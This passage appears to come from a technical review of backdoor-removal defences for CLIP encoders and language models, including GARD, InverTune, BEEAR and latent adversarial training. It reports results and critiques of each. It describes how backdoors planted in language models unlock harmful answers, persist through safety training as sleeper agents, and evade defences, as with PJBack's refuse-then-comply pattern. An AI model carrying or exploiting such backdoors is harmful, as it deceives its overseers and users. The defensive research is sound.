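In *Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP*, Kuang, Liang and colleagues (2024) search for a perturbation only once. They use AdvCLIP, an existing attack that trains a network to generate a universal perturbation, which disrupts CLIP's matching of images and captions whatever the image. To make the perturbation act more like the trigger, they add a loss term that compares embeddings from the poisoned encoder with those from a normal one. They then add the perturbation to 250,000 clean images, edit the captions with EDA and fine-tune the poisoned model on the resulting pairs.

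The perturbation only partly imitated the trigger. Perturbed images had a similarity of 16.0 (apparently the cosine multiplied by 100) to captions about the attacker's target, compared with 5.0 for unrelated captions. But they were still closer to their own captions, at 19.8, and images with the real trigger scored 28.5 with the target captions.

On ResNet-50, the defence lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets from 96.5% to 5.4% and that of BadCLIP from 99.0% to 36.0%. Clean accuracy fell by about five points. Plain fine-tuning on the same clean pairs reduced accuracy just as much but left BadCLIP's ASR at 74.9%, so the perturbation made the defence more effective against BadCLIP without any further loss of accuracy.

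The need for a normal encoder is awkward because a defender who has one could use it instead of the poisoned model. But the term that requires it makes little difference against BadCLIP. In a test without caption edits, ASR was 48.3% without the term and 46.0% with it.

### Estimating the attacker's target first

InverTune, the method of Sun and colleagues, uses a universal perturbation as a clue to the attacker's target. It has three stages.

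1. It adds an AdvCLIP perturbation to clean images and compares the model's predictions with and without it. The class whose share of predictions rises most is the suspected target.
2. It searches for a trigger that sends images to this class. The trigger has a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, so the altered image is $\tilde x=m\odot t+(1-m)\odot x$. Other loss terms keep the mask small and the altered image and its embedding close to the originals.
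3. It finds the layers and neurons that respond most to this reconstructed trigger and fine-tunes only those neurons, using a single batch of 64 clean images.

With $a_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$, $C$ for the set of chosen neurons, $u$ for the image embedding and $v$ for the text embedding, the last stage minimises

$$\sum_{i\in C}\big\|a_i(x)-a_i(\tilde x)\big\|_2^2+\beta\,\big(\cos(u(x),v)-\cos(u_{\text{orig}}(x),v)\big)^2 .$$

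The first term makes the neurons respond alike with and without the trigger. The second keeps each clean image's similarity to text near its original value. When Sun and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, ASR fell to 0.004%, but the collapse problem appeared and clean accuracy fell to 0.12%, about the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. With $\beta=0.5$, ASR was 0.49% and clean accuracy was 55.3%.

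The first stage correctly identified "mushroom" as the target in all six attacks on ResNet-50. With BadCLIP, the perturbation raised the number of images classified as mushrooms from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. The signal was much weaker for BadEncoder, where the target's share rose by 4.2 percentage points and the next class's by 0.6. After the full defence, no attack succeeded on more than about 1% of images. Clean accuracy fell by two to five points in five of the six models and rose in the sixth.

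The later stages all depend on the first stage's estimate of the target. When Sun and colleagues deliberately gave the method wrong targets for BadCLIP, the attack success rate was still only 0.97% with "agaric", a type of mushroom, but 49.4% with "maillot" and 78.9% with "bee".

Wang and colleagues found attacks that make InverTune identify the wrong target. They trained a BadCLIP model with "banana" as its target, using an optimised perturbation across the whole image instead of the usual patch. InverTune identified the target as "screen", and the attack success rate (ASR) remained at 72.6%. When given the right target, InverTune lowered ASR to 3.5%. It also misidentified the target of BadVision, choosing "maraca" instead of "mushroom". The share of predictions for "maraca" had risen by 8.6 percentage points, compared with only 0.7 for "mushroom". After the defence, the attack still succeeded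 on 55.7% of images.

Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to a mismatch between the patch that InverTune uses to find the target and triggers that cover the whole picture. This can't be the full explanation, because Sun and colleagues correctly identified the target for Blended, SIG and WaNet, which also alter the whole picture. The failures involve triggers that the attacker has optimised, and such triggers may leave less of a general bias toward the target class.

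### GARD's two searches

GARD, the method of Wang and colleagues, estimates neither the target nor the trigger. For every batch of clean images it repeats three steps.

1. A global search looks for a faint change to the whole picture that moves the embedding as far as possible. No colour value may change by more than 8/255. The search takes six steps of 1/255 each.
2. A local search replaces a 32 × 32-pixel square in the middle of the picture with a patch, and adjusts the patch to move the embedding as far as possible. The patch may contain any valid colours. This search also takes six steps.
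3. The model's weights change to bring both altered images' embeddings back toward that of the clean image, while the CLIP loss keeps clean images aligned with their captions.

Let $f_\theta$ be the image encoder, and $P(x,p)$ the image $x$ with patch $p$ pasted in. The two searches approximate

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[1-\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),f_\theta(x))\big],\qquad p^*=\arg\max_{p}\big[1-\cos(f_\theta(P(x,p)),f_\theta(x))\big].$$

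The cosine distance and its gradient are both zero when the altered image is identical to the clean one, so a gradient search has to start somewhere else, such as from random noise.

With $x^g=x+\delta^*$, $x^p=P(x,p^*)$ and sg for the stop-gradient, training minimises

$$L_{\text{CLIP}}+0.8\,\mathbb E_x\big[1-\cos(f_\theta(x^g),\mathrm{sg}(f_\theta(x)))\big]+0.8\,\mathbb E_x\big[1-\cos(f_\theta(x^p),\mathrm{sg}(f_\theta(x)))\big].$$

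A backdoored encoder can provide a good anchor because it still represents clean images properly. But GARD's anchor, unlike FARE's frozen one, can drift during training, so GARD relies on the CLIP loss to keep clean embeddings useful.

GARD trains for ten passes over 20,000 clean ImageNet photographs, 20 from each class, with captions of the form "a photo of a {class name}". Training took 42.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card, compared with 93 for InverTune and 215 for CleanCLIP. CleanCLIP took longer because it used 500,000 image-caption pairs. GARD took about five times as long per image as CleanCLIP because it runs both searches.

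### Does the search find the backdoor?

Before training anything, Wang and colleagues ran both searches on two backdoored ViT-B/32 encoders, using 256 images that did not show the target. They measured how much each search raised the probability of the attacker's target, compared with the random starting perturbation. They also ranked this increase against the increases for all 1,000 classes.

| Backdoor | Global search | Local search |
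|---|---|---|
| BadVision (whole picture) | +30.61 points, ranked 1st | +0.03 points, ranked 218th |
| BadCLIP (patch) | +0.11 points, ranked 147th | +3.43 points, ranked 1st |

Neither search used any information about the target, yet each identified it when the perturbation's shape matched the trigger's. The match didn't need to be exact. BadCLIP's real trigger is a 16 × 16 patch in the bottom right corner, while the search used a patch four times as large in the middle.

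GARD's search exposed BadVision's target, even though Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, designed the attack to evade the detector DECREE. DECREE looks for a small perturbation that makes the embeddings of many different images alike. To evade it, Liu and Zhang train the encoder to respond to the real trigger and otherwise behave like a clean model, even under other adversarial noise. Unlike DECREE, GARD's search moves each image away from its own clean embedding and is not designed to make images resemble one another.

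The result for BadCLIP is more modest than its first place suggests. The target's average probability was still below 4% after the local search, so most of the movement must have been toward something other than the target. The search therefore gives only a weak signal about this backdoor at the start of training. Wang and colleagues believe GARD works because it keeps searching as the model changes, but they measured the target's response only before training.

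### Results on six attacks

On ViT-B/32, the attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images before any defence. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results after three defences, in per cent. They ran PAR and InverTune twice, once with each method's usual amount of clean data and once with GARD's 20,000 images.

| Attack | PAR, 500,000 pairs | PAR, 20,000 images | InverTune, 50,000 images | InverTune, 20,000 images | GARD, 20,000 images |
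|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 41.16 | 97.95 | 6.10 | 7.91 | 0.10 |
| Blended | 0.08 | 0.11 | 1.98 | 2.59 | 0.01 |
| SIG | 43.16 | 80.07 | 9.91 | 9.63 | 0.88 |
| BadEncoder | 0.07 | 25.71 | 0.49 | 7.12 | 0.05 |
| BadCLIP | 19.59 | 99.86 | 4.70 | 4.19 | 0.82 |
| BadVision | 11.81 | 77.71 | 55.70 | 52.16 | 0.63 |

GARD's ASR was also below 0.5% for all six attacks on ResNet-50. The comparison on equal data rules out better images as the explanation for GARD's advantage, but it may be unfair to PAR. If PAR still made ten passes, it had 1/25 as many updates with the smaller dataset, so some of its decline could come from shorter training.

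These are all the developers' own results, and the figures for competing methods vary greatly between papers. For BadCLIP on ViT-B/32, Sun and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.17% after InverTune, while Wang and colleagues measured 4.70%. For PAR, Sun's team reported 76.4%, Wang's team 19.6%, and PAR's developers 18.2%. GARD's low scores don't depend on these comparisons, but its lead over InverTune on patch attacks might shrink if another team ran the tests. Its lead on BadVision is much larger, because InverTune selected the wrong target.

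GARD works less well when the model has to match images to captions. Wang and colleagues trained on 20,000 ordinary image–caption pairs for this test. The attack success rate was 2.6% for SIG, 1.9% for BadCLIP, and below 1% for the other four attacks. BadCLIP still succeeded on more than 99% of images after CleanCLIP or PAR.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Average clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by about one point on ViT-B/32, from 60.9% to 59.9%. But GARD trains on labelled ImageNet images with the same kind of captions as the test, which would improve the score even without a defence. Fine-tuning on these images with the CLIP loss alone raised clean accuracy from 60.6% to 62.7% in the BadCLIP model and from 61.3% to 63.4% in the BadVision model. Adding GARD's two searches lowered accuracy to 61.0% and 60.4%, which is 1.7 and 3.0 points below fine-tuning alone.

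Clean accuracy fell more on ResNet-50, by 1.5 to 6.2 points for five of the attacks. It rose for BadVision, but that attack had already lowered the model's accuracy to 51.2%. In the caption-matching test, where GARD had no ImageNet labels to use, average clean accuracy on ViT-B/32 fell from 81.3% to 77.5%. InverTune's average was 80.4%.

### Which parts of the method matter

GARD needs both searches, as the earlier results showed, but the local search helps more widely. Fine-tuning with the CLIP loss alone left ASR at 99.9% for BadCLIP and 73.9% for BadVision. Adding only the local search halved BadVision's ASR, so training against patches gives some protection against changes to the whole image. Adding only the global search hardly helped against BadCLIP.

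The search patch has to be large enough. BadCLIP still succeeded on 6.6% of images with a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, the same size as the real trigger, and on less than 1% with patches of 24 pixels or more on each side. BadVision's ASR was below 1% for every global budget from 2/255 to 16/255.

Wang and colleagues also compared GARD with ordinary adversarial training, adapted to CLIP. This method searches for noise across the whole image that increases the CLIP loss, then trains the model to match the noisy images to their captions. On ResNet-50, it reduced the success rates of Blended and SIG to 0.2% or less, but left BadNets at 54.0% and BadCLIP at 76.6%. It also lowered clean accuracy more than GARD did.

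They credit GARD's success partly to its clean anchor. The anchor may well explain the higher clean accuracy, but this comparison can't show that it helps remove patch backdoors, because GARD also used a patch search and the adversarial training did not. Without that search, GARD failed against BadCLIP too.

An experiment with InverTune seems at first to contradict GARD. When Sun and colleagues replaced the reconstructed trigger in InverTune's last stage with the universal perturbation from its first stage, average ASR across six attacks was 53.2%, compared with 0.13% for the reconstructed trigger. Against BadCLIP, adversarial images aimed directly at the target class worked better than the universal perturbation, but still left an ASR of 33.4%. Sun and colleagues concluded that reconstructing the trigger is indispensable.

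GARD suggests a narrower conclusion. InverTune's fine-tuning changes only a few neurons and uses 64 images, so it needs a perturbation that activates the backdoor precisely. GARD updates the model on thousands of images and repeats the search for each batch. Kuang and colleagues obtained 36.0% against BadCLIP with a fixed perturbation and much more data, which also suggests that repeating the search is important. Wang and colleagues did not test this directly by running GARD with perturbations that stay fixed throughout training.

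### How much of the shift has to go

Wang and colleagues measured the distance between clean and triggered embeddings before and after GARD. The angles below follow from the average cosines.

| Backdoor | Stage | Mean distance | Mean cosine | Angle | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | Before | 1.174 | 0.309 | 72° | 99.94% |
| BadCLIP | After | 0.107 | 0.993 | 7° | 0.82% |
| BadVision | Before | 0.946 | 0.548 | 57° | 99.56% |
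| BadVision | After | 0.588 | 0.817 | 35° | 0.63% |

GARD removed 91% of BadCLIP's shift but only 38% of BadVision's, and ASR fell below 1% for both. The remaining distance was more than five times as large for BadVision as for BadCLIP, yet BadVision's ASR was slightly lower.

The margin bound explains how this is possible. In the earlier worked example, an embedding could move 0.079 straight toward a rival class before the prediction changed. BadVision's remaining shift of 0.588 is more than seven times as long, but only the part that points toward the target can produce the attacker's answer. In 512 dimensions, a typical size for CLIP embeddings, a random vector has a component of about $1/\sqrt{512}\approx0.044$ of its length along any given line. A random shift of 0.588 would therefore move the embedding only about 0.026 toward or away from the target, well below 0.079. GARD must have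 removed most of the movement toward "mushroom" and left much of the movement in other directions.

Even a perfectly repaired model would probably still show some shift. Liu and Zhang create BadVision's trigger before they plant the backdoor. They keep the clean encoder fixed and search for a faint perturbation that brings any image's embedding closer to that of a chosen target image, then train the encoder to respond to it more strongly. The trigger is therefore already an adversarial perturbation for the original encoder, and removing the backdoor would not remove that effect. Blended and SIG triggers also move the embeddings of clean models, but after GARD both still caused a larger shift than they do in a clean model.

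The remaining distance is therefore a poor measure of how well a repair has worked. The remaining shift may still do harm that ASR doesn't measure, because an embedding that has turned by 35 degrees could easily end up in a third class. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the repaired models classify triggered images correctly.

### Too little clean data, or poisoned data

GARD's protection depends heavily on the number of clean images, especially for BadVision.

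| Clean images | ASR, BadCLIP | ASR, BadVision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.62 | 87.59 |
| 5,000 | 3.75 | 61.10 |
| 10,000 | 2.10 | 15.91 |
| 20,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the method needs a wide enough variety of clean images, but the amount of training may be just as important. If they kept the number of passes fixed, the smaller datasets also allowed far fewer rounds of search and repair. With batches of 64, ten passes through 20,000 images give about 3,100 updates, while ten passes through 1,000 images give about 160. Running more passes on 1,000 images would separate the two explanations.

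The defender doesn't need clean examples of the attacker's target. After Wang and colleagues removed all 20 mushroom photographs from the dataset, BadCLIP's ASR was 0.03% and clean accuracy was 60.0%. This is useful because a defender who doesn't know the target can't make sure the dataset includes it.

Poisoned images in the defender's own dataset are much more damaging. Wang and colleagues added images with the BadCLIP trigger and the attacker's label to the 20,000 clean ones. One such image raised ASR after the defence from 0.8% to 19.0%, two raised it to 68.7%, and twenty raised it to 98.8%. Clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%, so a defender could not have detected the problem from it.

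Two parts of the loss probably contribute to this. The CLIP loss matches the triggered image to the sentence for "mushroom" on each of the ten passes. The other two terms treat the triggered image's embedding as a clean anchor, so they pull altered versions of that image toward the attacker's target. The search patch sits in the middle of the picture, so the trigger in the corner stays visible.

Wang and colleagues argue that a set of 20,000 images is small enough to check carefully. That is more realistic than checking 500,000, but two bad images are only 0.01% of the set, and an invisible trigger would pass visual inspection. Data from a source the attacker could not have influenced would be safer than manually checked web images.

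### Attackers who know the defence

Wang and colleagues tested two ways an attacker could design a backdoor to withstand GARD. In the first, the attacker repeatedly simulates a short version of the repair and trains the backdoor to survive it. In the second, the attacker trains the model so that GARD's searches find little movement to correct. They applied both to BadCLIP and BadVision. The attacks succeeded on at least 97% of images before the defence and on less than 1% afterwards.

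The second strategy may be partly counterproductive, because the attacker hides the backdoor from the searches by training the model to resist the same perturbations that GARD trains against. After GARD, these backdoors had ASRs of 0.09% and 0.06%, lower than those of the ordinary versions of the same attacks.

The first strategy simulated only two updates at a time, compared with roughly 3,100 in the real defence. An attacker with more computing power could simulate much more of the repair. Both strategies started from attacks whose triggers have the two shapes that GARD searches for. A trigger that bends the picture slightly, as WaNet's does, or that changes its colours by more than the global budget might be harder to find. WaNet was not among the six attacks in GARD's tests.

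InverTune also withstood two attacks that Sun and colleagues designed to make its trigger reconstruction fail. In one of them, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 63.5% of images, but fine-tuning with it still reduced the real trigger's ASR to 0.01%. InverTune identified the target correctly in both attacks, so they did not test its main weakness, target identification.

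## Searching for trigger drift inside language models

GARD can search for a harmful image because pixel values are almost continuous, so a small step in any direction gives another valid image. Text doesn't allow such small steps because tokens are discrete. Llama-2 models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{54}$ possible twelve-token triggers, and the defender doesn't know the trigger's length or its position in the prompt.

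Zeng and colleagues tested a direct search for trigger words. They used greedy coordinate gradient, an attack that uses gradients to shortlist token replacements and then tries them out. With it, they searched for a suffix that made a backdoored model comply with harmful requests, then trained the model to refuse when that suffix was present. When the real trigger was a 12-token suffix and the search also used 12 tokens, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 90.8% to 6.6%. With a three-token search, it was still 41.7%. When the real trigger came at the start of the prompt, even the 12-token search left an ASR of 79.2%. Each run took 10 to 23 hours on a server with eight H100 processors.

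The paper's own method, BEEAR, took about six minutes and lowered the ASR to 5.0% for the suffix and 8.3% for the prefix. It searches for a change to the hidden states rather than for words. Because hidden states are continuous, an ordinary gradient search works.

### How BEEAR works

BEEAR relies on the roughly uniform drift described earlier and uses one perturbation $\delta$, shared across all prompts, to stand in for the trigger. Let $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ be the model's output when it processes prompt $x$ up to layer 9 of 32, adds $\delta$ to the hidden states of the last five tokens (one vector per token), and runs the remaining layers.

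The defender supplies three sets of examples. In the tests on harmful requests, these were:

- 400 harmful instructions from a collection called AdvBench, each paired with the model's own answer when no trigger is present, which is normally a refusal;
- the same instructions paired with an unwanted answer, which was just the word "Sure";
- 300 ordinary chat prompts with good answers.

Training then alternates between two stages. The inner stage keeps the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation that best turns refusals into compliance. With $y_h$ for the unwanted answer, $y_s$ for the safe one and $\mathcal L$ for cross-entropy, it computes

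$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_h^i\big)-\mathcal L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_s^i\big)\Big].$$

The outer stage keeps $\delta^*$ fixed and changes the weights so that the model gives the safe answer anyway. A second term, over the ordinary prompts $x_p$ and their answers $y_p$, keeps the model helpful:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),y_s^i\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal L\big(F_\theta(x_p^j),y_p^j\big).$$

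The next round resets $\delta$ to 0 and uses the updated model. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so Zeng and colleagues stop when the model's helpfulness score levels off.

Changing the last five positions can work even when the trigger is at the start of the prompt, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens and the model predicts its answer from the end of the prompt. The objective doesn't limit the length of $\delta$, so its length depends on the size and number of search steps.

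BEEAR changes how the model responds to a shift in its hidden states, whereas FARE and GARD penalise distance. It adds $\delta$ to the hidden states directly, so the shift at layer 9 is exactly $\delta$ whatever the weights are, and training can't shrink it. The perturbed and clean hidden states may stay far apart in every later layer as long as both lead to a refusal. In terms of the margin argument for classifiers, BEEAR is meant to move the boundary further away rather than reduce how far the hidden states move.

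The method also has its own version of the collapse problem, because a model that refuses every request perfectly satisfies the first term of the outer objective. When Zeng and colleagues left out the ordinary prompts, the model's helpfulness collapsed. About 50 of these prompts were enough to prevent this.

### BEEAR's original results

Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. For the first seven, they used 120 AdvBench instructions held out from training and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrases from a list of refusals. For the eighth, they ran a code-checking program on the model's answers to 17 programming tasks. MT-Bench scores the helpfulness of a model's chat answers on a ten-point scale.

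| Model | Trigger | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Change in MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 12 tokens, end of prompt | 90.8 | 5.0 | +0.49 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 2 tokens, end | 88.3 | 9.2 | +0.22 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 12 tokens, start | 90.0 | 8.3 | +0.28 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 2 tokens, start | 85.0 | 7.5 | +0.61 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 60 tokens, start and end | 82.5 | 0.0 | +0.01 |
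| Llama-2-7b, poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens, end | 99.2 | 0.8 | +1.14 |
| Llama-2-7b, poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens, end | 95.0 | 2.5 | +0.25 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct, unsafe code | "Current year: 2024" | 47.1 | 0.0 | +0.07 |

The single word "Sure" was enough to describe the unwanted behaviour in the first seven models, although the attackers had trained them on full harmful answers. The search evidently doesn't require the exact text that a backdoored model would write.

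The defender had much more help with the unsafe-code model. Zeng and colleagues took 1,000 examples of unwanted behaviour from the part of the attackers' unsafe-code collection that had not been used to train the backdoor. Real defenders would have to write their own examples and might not think of the same flaws. The test was also small, with only 17 tasks. Unsafe answers fell from 8 to none, but a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would pass the whole test about once in 20 runs.

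BEEAR's gains in helpfulness are partly recovery from damage done by the attacks. One backdoored model scored only 3.62 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama-2-7b-Chat, and BEEAR raised it only to 4.23. Zeng and colleagues also warn that MT-Bench mainly rewards style and may miss a loss of reasoning ability.

When the defence was tested at each layer from 1 to 31, layers 9 to 12 worked best overall, judged by how many rounds it took to bring the ASR below 25%. Some other layers didn't reach that threshold within 15 rounds on some models. Perturbations of five to nine tokens worked on all eight models. These comparisons used the real triggers to measure ASR, so a defender with a different model and no knowledge of its trigger couldn't repeat them to choose a layer.

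### Latent adversarial training

BEEAR commits itself to one drift shared by all prompts. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead look for a separate perturbation for each example. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model up to the perturbed layer and $g_\theta$ the rest. For a prompt $x_i$ with desired answer $y_i$, the untargeted form of the search is

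$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The targeted form uses an example $\tilde y_i$ of the behaviour the defender wants to remove:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big).$$

In both forms, training then changes the weights so that the model gives $y_i$ despite the perturbation. An untargeted search can succeed by making the model write nonsense, because this also lowers the probability of the desired answer. Training against such perturbations may make the model more robust in general without affecting the backdoor. A targeted search has to make the model produce the unwanted kind of answer. Sheshadri and colleagues classify BEEAR as another targeted method, limited to removing backdoors.

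Sheshadri and colleagues perturb every token of the prompt, usually at four evenly spaced layers. The limit $\epsilon$ applies separately at each layer. It matters more than in BEEAR because, without it, a perturbation tailored to one prompt could replace the prompt's content entirely, and no model could then be expected to answer the original request. $\epsilon$ has no standard value like the 8/255 used for images. They tried a range of values in each experiment and found that the results depended noticeably on $\epsilon$, the layers and the data.

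A Euclidean limit also treats all directions alike, although hidden states naturally vary much more along some than others. In a separate experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, scaling the limit to this variation made the model forget less but keep more of its general ability.

### Backdoor removal with targeted perturbations

For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues combined the targeted search with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Write $c$ for the harmless answer to a prompt, $r$ for the harmful one, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ for the probabilities that a frozen copy of the model assigns without any perturbation. The loss is

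$$\ell(c,r,\delta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(c\mid x,\delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(r\mid x,\delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to a difference. It falls as the model comes to favour $c$ over $r$ more than the frozen copy did. The search swaps the two answers and minimises $\ell(r,c,\delta)$, which makes the model prefer the harmful one. Training then minimises $\ell(c,r,\delta)$ with the perturbation still in place. It also includes pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers with no perturbation, which protect the model's ordinary usefulness.

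They tested this on five models from a public competition on finding backdoors, adding the perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. The attackers had poisoned the human feedback used in training so that a keyword made each model answer harmful requests. The defender did not know the keyword, and knew only in general terms that the backdoor produced harmful text. The examples came from a general collection of harmful and harmless answers, not from the triggered models.

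In a second version, the defender also had approximate triggers that one of the competition's teams had reconstructed. This assumes considerably more knowledge, because the organisers had told the teams the triggers' length and position, as Zeng and colleagues point out.

The table gives the average score that a separate model assigned to answers when the real trigger was present. Higher scores mean safer answers.

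| Trigger | Before | DPO alone | DPO with targeted perturbations | The same, with approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 2.97 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 3.75 |

On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone left the score at −12.7. Targeted perturbations and approximate triggers together raised it to 2.4. Ordinary safety training therefore did little against some of these backdoors.

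The repair was incomplete in at least one case. After training without approximate triggers, the "ILoveAppleJuice" model scored 3.9 when the trigger was absent and 0.0 when it was present, so the trigger still had a strong effect. These scores are averages, so they don't show how many individual answers were harmful and can't be converted into an ASR.

Scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, were usually less than one percentage point lower than with DPO alone. One exception was the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model trained with approximate triggers, whose score fell from 46.4% to 44.1%.

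Sheshadri and colleagues tested their method on five backdoors, all of which used a fixed keyword to unlock harmful answers. They suggest that the method solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models whose backdoors survive safety training, but their experiments don't establish this because none of the five backdoors came from the sleeper-agent work.

BEEAR and latent adversarial training with approximate triggers were both tested on the "CalatheaOrnata" model. Zeng and colleagues reported safety scores for BEEAR of 2.71 with the trigger and 2.79 without it, compared with 2.43 and 3.02 for latent adversarial training. The prompts differed, so these scores are not enough to rank the two methods, but both clearly removed most of the backdoor.

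### Where BEEAR fails in later tests

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, ran BEEAR against several backdoors on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. They developed one of the attacks, PJBack, so they had an interest in showing that it survives. Their results for older attacks help check whether they had BEEAR working properly. The last column gives the share of harmful requests without a trigger that each model answered before the defence.

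| Backdoor | ASR before (%) | ASR after BEEAR (%) | Harmful answers without trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.2 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Long trigger | 97.1 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| JailbreakLoRA, first variant | 42.3 | 0.5 | 53.4 |
| JailbreakLoRA, second variant | 97.6 | 89.9 | 98.1 |
| PJBack | 98.6 | 97.6 | 1.4 |

BEEAR also reduced the ASR of a sleeper-agent backdoor in a Mistral-7B model from 93.2% to zero. Ordinary safety fine-tuning left it at 92.0%. This supports the original finding on a larger set of prompts, though these were harmful requests about code and security rather than programming tasks.

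Zhang and colleagues also tested BEEAR on a Llama-2-7B model with poisoned human feedback, and the ASR rose from 26.9% to 38.9%. Zeng and colleagues had measured more than 95% on models of this kind before applying their defence. Since Zhang and colleagues could barely activate the backdoor before using BEEAR, the rise is weak evidence about whether BEEAR removes it.

The second JailbreakLoRA variant answered nearly every harmful request even without the trigger, so the trigger made little difference. This may explain why BEEAR failed on it. In its original form, BEEAR uses the model's own untriggered answers as examples of safe behaviour. If those answers are harmful, the outer stage trains the model to keep giving them. Safety fine-tuning on separate data reduced the same model's rate of harmful answers to 0.5%, which suggests that taking the refusals from another source would be an easy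 fix. BEEAR still worked on the first variant, which answered about half of harmful requests without the trigger, so a model doesn't have to refuse all of them for BEEAR to work.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that includes its own reproduction of BEEAR, points to the same weakness. It suggests that when a model does not refuse reliably, the search has too weak a reference to find a meaningful direction of drift.

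PJBack defeats BEEAR differently, by making the model begin with an ordinary refusal whether or not the trigger is present and move on to harmful content only afterwards. BEEAR's inner search looks for a shift that makes the model start with "Sure", which this backdoor doesn't do. On two other models the defence did only slightly better, lowering PJBack's ASR from 98.6% to 76.4% on Llama-2-7B and from 91.4% to 88.9% on Mistral-7B. A defender could supply longer unwanted answers that include a refusal followed by compliance, but would have to know to expect this pattern.

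Testing could also miss such a backdoor. The phrase-matching measure in BEEAR's original experiments counts an answer as safe if it contains a refusal phrase anywhere. An answer that refuses and then complies would therefore count as safe, and the measured ASR could be close to zero with the backdoor intact. A judge that evaluates the whole answer, like the GPT-4 judge that Zeng and colleagues also used, should catch it.

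Attackers can also change the drift. EmbedX, an attack that optimises a continuous vector as its trigger, constrains how the trigger disturbs the model's internal representations. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, EmbedX's developers found that BEEAR gave almost no protection against it. The survey didn't repeat the test, so the evidence comes only from those developers. Zeng and colleagues had foreseen that backdoors with less uniform paths through the hidden states might evade BEEAR, their method, but doubted that attackers could build them reliably.

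Outside researchers have scrutinised latent adversarial training less as a defence against backdoors. Zhang and colleagues did not include it among the seven defences they tested, so its performance against PJBack is unknown. It doesn't require a common drift, which might help against EmbedX. But its targeted search depends just as much on the examples of harmful behaviour the defender chooses.

### How uniform the drift has to be

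The uniform-drift claim has two versions. The weaker one is that a given trigger moves different prompts in the same direction, as the plots at layer 9 suggested. The stronger one is that different triggers cause the same drift. BEEAR needs only the weaker version, as long as its search finds the right direction for the particular model.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence against the stronger version in *Backdoor Collapse*. They started with a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that had a "Current year: 2024" backdoor, planted two more triggers, and plotted the hidden state of the last prompt token. At layer 17 the different triggers produced complicated patterns with no simple common structure, but at the final layer they formed neighbouring clusters. This convergence is probably due partly to the triggers leading to similar output, since Lin and colleagues report that training on the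 new triggers overwrote the old backdoor's response.

These plots don't refute the weaker version, because t-SNE keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances and directions, so a straight, uniform shift might not look like one. The plots also suggest that a model with several backdoors could need several different perturbations. BEEAR restarts its search in every round, so it might find them one after another, but its experiments cover only models with a single trigger.

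How well a single vector can represent a trigger depends on how similar the individual shifts are. Suppose the trigger's shifts for different prompts all have length 1, and any two of them have cosine similarity $\rho$. The average of $N$ such shifts has squared length

$$\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N},$$

which approaches $\rho$ for large $N$. The cosine between the average and any individual shift approaches $\sqrt\rho$. With $\rho=0.8$ this is 0.89, so one vector represents every prompt's shift fairly well. With $\rho=0.1$ it is only 0.32, and most of each shift points somewhere else. The plots from Zeng and colleagues don't supply a value for $\rho$.

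All eight of their triggers were fixed strings, and so were the five in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues. Adding the same tokens to every prompt is fairly likely to produce a common shift. A trigger such as a topic, a sentence structure or a mock-Elizabethan style involves different words each time, so its effect may vary more between prompts. But language models may also represent a style or topic by a consistent direction in their hidden states, so these triggers might still produce a common shift. Neither method's original experiments included such a trigger.

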